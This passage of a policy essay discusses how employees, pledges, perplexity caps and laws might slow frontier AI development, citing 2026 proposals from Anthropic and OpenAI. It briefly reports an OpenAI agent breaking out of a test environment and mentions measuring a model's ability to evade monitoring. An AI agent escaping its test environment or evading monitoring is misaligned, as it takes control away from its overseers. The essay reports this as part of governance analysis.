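Employees may also be bad at judging how much safer their own company is. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and still thinks it selects for altruistic people. But if you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, almost anything that keeps it ahead starts to look altruistic. Zarkesh was disturbed that Anthropic seemed to need such a strong reason before it would risk falling behind.

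In Zarkesh's account, this changed Anthropic's strategy step by step. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each step may have seemed reasonable to the people who took it, since their competitors were making progress too.

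The same belief gives the company a reason to think badly of its rivals. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as careful, Anthropic would find it harder to justify its own speed. Employees also have a personal reason, because someone who took a job to do good finds it painful to consider that the work may be harmful. Zarkesh saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving and after hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic.

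This is one former employee's account, and leaving can bias people too, because someone who has given up a valuable job has a reason to believe that leaving was right. But even if Zarkesh is only partly right, that is a problem for Alexander's third premise. The fallback requires a company to give up its lead at the critical moment, after years in which it has treated that lead as essential and its staff have found reasons to keep it.

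One defence is for employees to write down, while they are calm, what would make them leave. A researcher might resolve to quit if the company released a model that its own safety team had judged too dangerous. Anthropic's old commitment to pause served a similar purpose for the whole company, and its removal suggests that such promises are hard to keep when competitors are close.

Zarkesh has left Anthropic but is still trying to change it. In the letter, Zarkesh urges former colleagues to trust competitors more and to support an agreed way of pacing AI, even if Anthropic loses its position as a result. Zarkesh does not conclude that everyone should quit.

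### What OpenAI's staff won in 2023

Employees who act together can have far more influence than one who leaves. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Within five days of the dismissal, the board had agreed to take Altman back, and most of its members stepped down.

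This is the best evidence that the staff of a frontier company can force its leaders to do something. Without them, OpenAI would have had chips, models and a famous name, but hardly anyone to do the research. The directors gave in even though they had the legal power to choose the chief executive.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. Microsoft had promised jobs to anyone who left, so the signers weren't risking unemployment. Many of them also expected to sell some of their shares soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The company's collapse would have made those shares worth much less. Their demand was simple, and everyone could see whether the board had met it.

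Employees who demanded a slowdown would have few of these advantages. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of their shares, and no rival would hire them to do less research. If OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat, they would have moved to Microsoft and probably continued their work there.

OpenAI's employees also used their power to restore their chief executive after the board dismissed him. The board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit, and it was one of the few bodies able to restrain the company. It never clearly explained the dismissal, so we can't treat the episode as a simple contest between safety and speed. But the episode shows that well-organised employees may defend their company's growth, so we need to know what most of them want before we count on their leverage to slow AI.

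In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, so the employees changed what Google did but did not end the programme.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees later tried to prevent that kind of substitution. The Pentagon was reportedly negotiating with both companies for military terms that Anthropic had refused. In a joint letter, the employees accused officials of playing on each company's fear that its rival would accept. They wanted staff at both companies to know each other's position so that this tactic would fail, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. A letter like this helps people who would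 refuse only if enough others joined them.

### The union vote at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to unionise. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them. The campaign began largely because employees objected to the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. Google refused later that month but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

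The talks did not lead to recognition. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, for a ballot that would bind the company. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot had not taken place by the start of December. The union would represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people.

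The organisers want employees to be able to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armies automate killing. Worried staff could then turn down one project without quitting, and continue to argue with managers about the rest.

Google DeepMind maintains that a union can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. This is partly right, because the British law on compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. But an employer can agree to discuss more, and a company that fears losing its researchers may do so. Steinhorn reports that departures are a major concern for Google DeepMind, and that it hasn't laid anyone off in years.

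The organisers have also discussed "research strikes", in which employees would temporarily stop work on products such as the Gemini models, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. Strikers keep their jobs, so a strike doesn't hand the work permanently to less careful people. Liguori thinks AI companies could not cope with one, because their systems need constant maintenance, but she said staff were not close to striking.

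A strike at one company would do little to slow frontier AI. If Google DeepMind's London researchers stopped for a month, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain a month on them. The campaign also isn't trying to slow AI. One of the organisers told Steinhorn that AI staff in the US worry more about human extinction than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. Some Anthropic employees are reportedly interested. If unions formed at several companies, they could ask for the kind of conditional pause Irving describes, and they could agree to strike only if enough people at the other companies joined.

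Staff who want to organise may not have long to do so. The introduction to the Jacobin interview *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that technology workers have recently lost much of their power over employers, especially because of AI. Frontier researchers are still much scarcer than most programmers, but DeepMind's organisers expect companies to claim soon that AI can replace these researchers too, and want a union in place before then.

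## What would make a refusal to build frontier AI last

To slow the whole field, a refusal to build frontier AI would have to last for years as new staff, companies and money enter it. The norm against gene-edited babies has lasted partly because it is clear what the norm forbids, gatekeepers help enforce it, and most scientists give up little by following it. A norm against building frontier AI would start with none of these advantages, though researchers and companies could create some of them.

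### Where to draw the line

The easiest limit to write down is the size of a training run. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this in a single run, often far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A researcher who had promised never to work on a run above 10²⁶ could have helped build most of that year's Claude models without breaking the promise. A lower limit would work only until better methods made it too high as well.

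Automated AI research has no obvious starting point. Claude gradually came to write most of Anthropic's code, so programmers had no particular day on which to refuse to go further.

"Superintelligence" is harder still, because people may agree that a model deserves the name only after somebody has built it. The word is also losing its meaning. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Donald Trump ordered the federal government in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Under that usage, a promise not to build superintelligence would rule out work on any AI, including spam filters.

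### Perplexity as a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

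Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied 12 days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers to collaborate but finds three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures behind this objection:

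| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

Loss measures only how well a model predicts, so a limit on how low it can go could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. If companies were allowed less pre-training, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended.

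Companies would also have to agree on how to calculate the number. A model reads text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the page into 700 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7, so the second looks closer to a limit although it is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

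Even a limit that companies honestly followed would leave a lot of room for progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models of the same perplexity have gained capability about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a two-year cap would cause a delay of about a year. The estimate may not hold under a cap, because companies would put more effort into improving whatever the cap didn't cover.

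Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking all four measurements would give a fuller picture but a less clear limit, because they can disagree and a company that wants to continue can emphasise the most convenient one.

### Who would see a violation

A training run is easier to hide than a gene-edited baby because it happens inside a data centre. Kaplan's charts included three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that the company had not released. Until Anthropic published the charts, a researcher at OpenAI could only guess whether Anthropic was holding back.

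This is probably the easiest condition to improve. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could check a company's records and tell other companies whether it was keeping to an agreed limit. Anthropic accepted such evaluators in October. Even if they couldn't punish anyone, they would help a norm spread by showing who was following it.

### Who could enforce a refusal

Most of the possible gatekeepers either lack control over something AI companies need or have a reason to supply it:

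| Gatekeeper | What it controls | Why it might not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Jobs and training runs | They want the work done |
| Conferences | Publication and prestige | Companies keep their most valuable methods secret anyway |
| Universities | The training of new researchers | Their graduates want the jobs |
| Investors | Money for chips and salaries | They expect large profits |
| Cloud providers | Computing power | AI companies are major customers |

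Cloud providers have the most power to enforce such a refusal, because a company can train a model without publishing a paper but not without chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could, in principle, refuse to rent computing for runs above an agreed limit. But they also build their own models, and each has invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would be enforcing the norm against themselves.

Job applicants have some power too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why they did so. Amodei says those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Applicants give up little by refusing this way, since they already have another good job. But it works only for practices that at least one employer offers, and no frontier company recruits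 people by promising not to build the next model.

### What a refuser gives up

Anthropic's shares began trading in November and stood at about $98.85 on the 30th, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that price, a researcher who left with 20,000 unvested shares, which the company would hand over only if they stayed, would lose almost $2 million as well as their salary.

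A foreign researcher may also have to leave the country. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change immigration status. A researcher with a child in school might reasonably decide to keep working and leave it to U.S. citizens to refuse.

There is little support for people who leave. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report certain catastrophic risks, but it does not replace the salary of someone who quits. Some companies have also made leaving harder. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and could threaten to cancel shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the terms became public.

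Researchers could adopt a norm against doing capabilities research instead of one against working for an AI company at all. More people could follow it, because someone who moves to safety work at the same company can keep their salary, shares and visa. Anthropic has already moved capabilities researchers to safety work. The company would still have to agree to the transfer, though, and it could hire someone else for the old job.

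### Whether newcomers would inherit the norm

If the leading companies kept growing at their recent rates, newcomers would soon outnumber the people who had adopted a norm. Suppose everyone at a company adopts a norm today and nobody leaves. After two years, those people will make up only a quarter of the staff if it doubles every year, and only a ninth if it triples every year.

Newcomers might learn the norm from colleagues or at university, as young biologists learn that they shouldn't edit embryos that will be brought to term. But people who object to frontier AI are less likely to apply for jobs building it, so new hires will tend not to hold the norm. As companies automate more of the research, they can also expand it without hiring anybody who might care what colleagues think. A norm that depends on disapproval among researchers therefore needs support that outlasts any particular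 group of them, such as a professional code, a union contract or a law.

### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

Few researchers want to give up $2 million if nobody else joins their refusal. An assurance contract can reduce the risk of refusing alone because it binds signers only if enough people sign.

Suppose 3,000 researchers do most of the work at the leading companies. A pledge asks them to stop capabilities research for a year, and takes effect once 1,000 have signed. Stopping costs each of them $1 million. By the simple formula for research and computing, with an exponent of 0.6 for computing, the results would be:

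| | Researchers who stop | Total cost to them | Slowdown before anyone replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pledge, 100 sign | 100 | $100 million | 1.3% |
| Conditional pledge, 100 sign | 0 | Nothing | None |
| Conditional pledge, 1,000 sign | 1,000 | $1 billion | 15% |

The first 100 people to sign the unconditional pledge pay $100 million between them to delay a year's progress by about five days. Under the conditional pledge, the 100th signer pays nothing unless 900 more people join, which would make the refusal large enough to matter. If that signer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1,000, the expected cost of signing is $100,000.

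The contract also helps people who are waiting for each other. Suppose 100 researchers would stop whatever others did, and another 1,100 would stop if they were sure that at least 999 others would. If they have to resign one by one, only the first 100 will. But all 1,200 can sign a conditional pledge on the first day, because it commits them only to what they were already willing to do.

It could still fail if the count sticks at 200, because nobody would stop work and employers would learn that they have little to fear. The organisers could set a lower threshold, but then the refusal would achieve less and put off people who want to be part of a larger group.

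Signers might also break their promise once the pledge takes effect, because keeping it would cost each of them $1 million. Among the Elsevier signers who went on to publish, 38 per cent broke theirs, with much less at stake. At that rate only 620 of the 1,000 researchers would stop, and the slowdown would fall from 15 to about 9 per cent. Those who joined on the understanding that 999 others would stop might then go back to work too. A fund that paid each of the 1,000 signers $200,000 would make this less likely, but it would cost $200 million and cover only a fifth of what they gave up.

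Employers might learn the signers' names early and move the organisers to less important work. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret and publish only the total, but signers would have to trust that total. Secrecy also prevents people from admiring or disapproving of a colleague's choice until the pledge takes effect.

Finally, companies might fill the vacant posts, including by hiring abroad. If they could still double or triple their staff each year, they would replace 1,000 of 3,000 people in about four to seven months, before the pledge ended. If most of the signers worked at one company, its rivals would move ahead. Organisers could require a minimum number of signers from each company, but that would make the pledge harder to complete.

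Such a pledge may have more support than resignations suggest. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. A confidential conditional pledge would show how many of them would act on that belief, even if it never reached its threshold.

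### What happened to earlier AI pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading company announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched a new AI company four months later. The proposed limit was reasonably clear, but most of the signers weren't training such models, so they had no work of that kind to withhold.

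The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement did not call for resignations, and the companies continued their work. More than a year later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

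Anthropic's pledge looked more promising, because the company could stop the work itself. In 2023 it promised to halt training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It removed that commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests often didn't clearly show whether a model was dangerous, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. It replaced the commitment with a promise to be more open about risks and its plans for reducing them.

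These reasons have some merit. A company may do little good by stopping alone, and an unclear test makes it hard to know when to stop. But rivals and unclear tests were foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to halt is only useful if the company keeps it despite them. OpenAI's *Our principles* is more open about this weakness. It says OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before proceeding, but also that the principles may change and that OpenAI will explain when they do. Competitors can't rely much on a promise that OpenAI is free to change.

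On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported. It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but leaves the companies to police themselves.

Companies have been more willing to make short, voluntary halts than standing promises to stop. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. A company knows in advance roughly how far a short halt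 will set it back, but a standing promise to stop could make it lose the race.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November the heads of both companies proposed more lasting measures. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way of pacing frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei had earlier considered capping the computing power used for capabilities research, but now prefers to stop models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

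The speed limit would bar a company from using a new model to help build better ones for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of its own, but for only 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that is nearly useless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. The waits would then add at most:

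- at 14 days each: 6 × 14 = 84 days
- at 60 to 90 days each: 360 to 540 days

Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for research during each wait. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, and may lengthen them. Still, the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is a useful measure of how much longer a company would agree to wait if its rivals had to wait too.

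Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. As Parekh points out, they also gave the government no role in enforcement. Unlike Amodei's plan, which is a rule from the start, theirs would therefore begin as a norm and might later become a rule.

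### Whether the norm should become a law

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, would let the companies decide whether to slow down, arguing that they don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is true of a company acting alone, but competitors might well want the government's approval before agreeing to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts deals that limit competition.

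Sacks also calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to burden smaller rivals. The worry has some basis, since an audit that cost $10 million would take about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion in annual revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. If the exemption covered the developers of those models, they could overtake the companies that had to wait, and the law might not slow the field.

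A better argument for staying informal, at least for now, is that nobody yet knows what to measure. Kaplan found serious faults in perplexity less than two weeks after Pachocki proposed it. A company can change an internal limit in an afternoon, but if Congress had written perplexity into law, developers might have spent years moving their effort into reinforcement learning while lawmakers argued about an amendment.

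But informal limits are weakest when people have the most to lose by keeping to them. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Anthropic's abandoned pledge supports this. A law would bind newcomers who never signed anything, investors who don't care what researchers think, and companies that would otherwise gain by waiting for the others to stop. It can also outlast the people who campaigned for it, as the ban on supersonic flight over land has.

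The two approaches can also work in sequence. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2018) argued that if AI researchers agreed on norms first, their conventions could "become templates for law". Molecular biologists did something similar in 1975, when they worked out precautions that a funder adopted the following year. Companies could use voluntary waiting periods to learn which definitions people evade and which records an inspector needs, and lawmakers could then copy the version that worked. But the voluntary stage could become permanent. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

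Congress may be more willing to act in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, although President Trump could still veto a bill. Even a strict American law would not bind developers in China, who are close enough behind to benefit from an American slowdown. Some people therefore think only a treaty would last, with inspectors who could check large data centres in both countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
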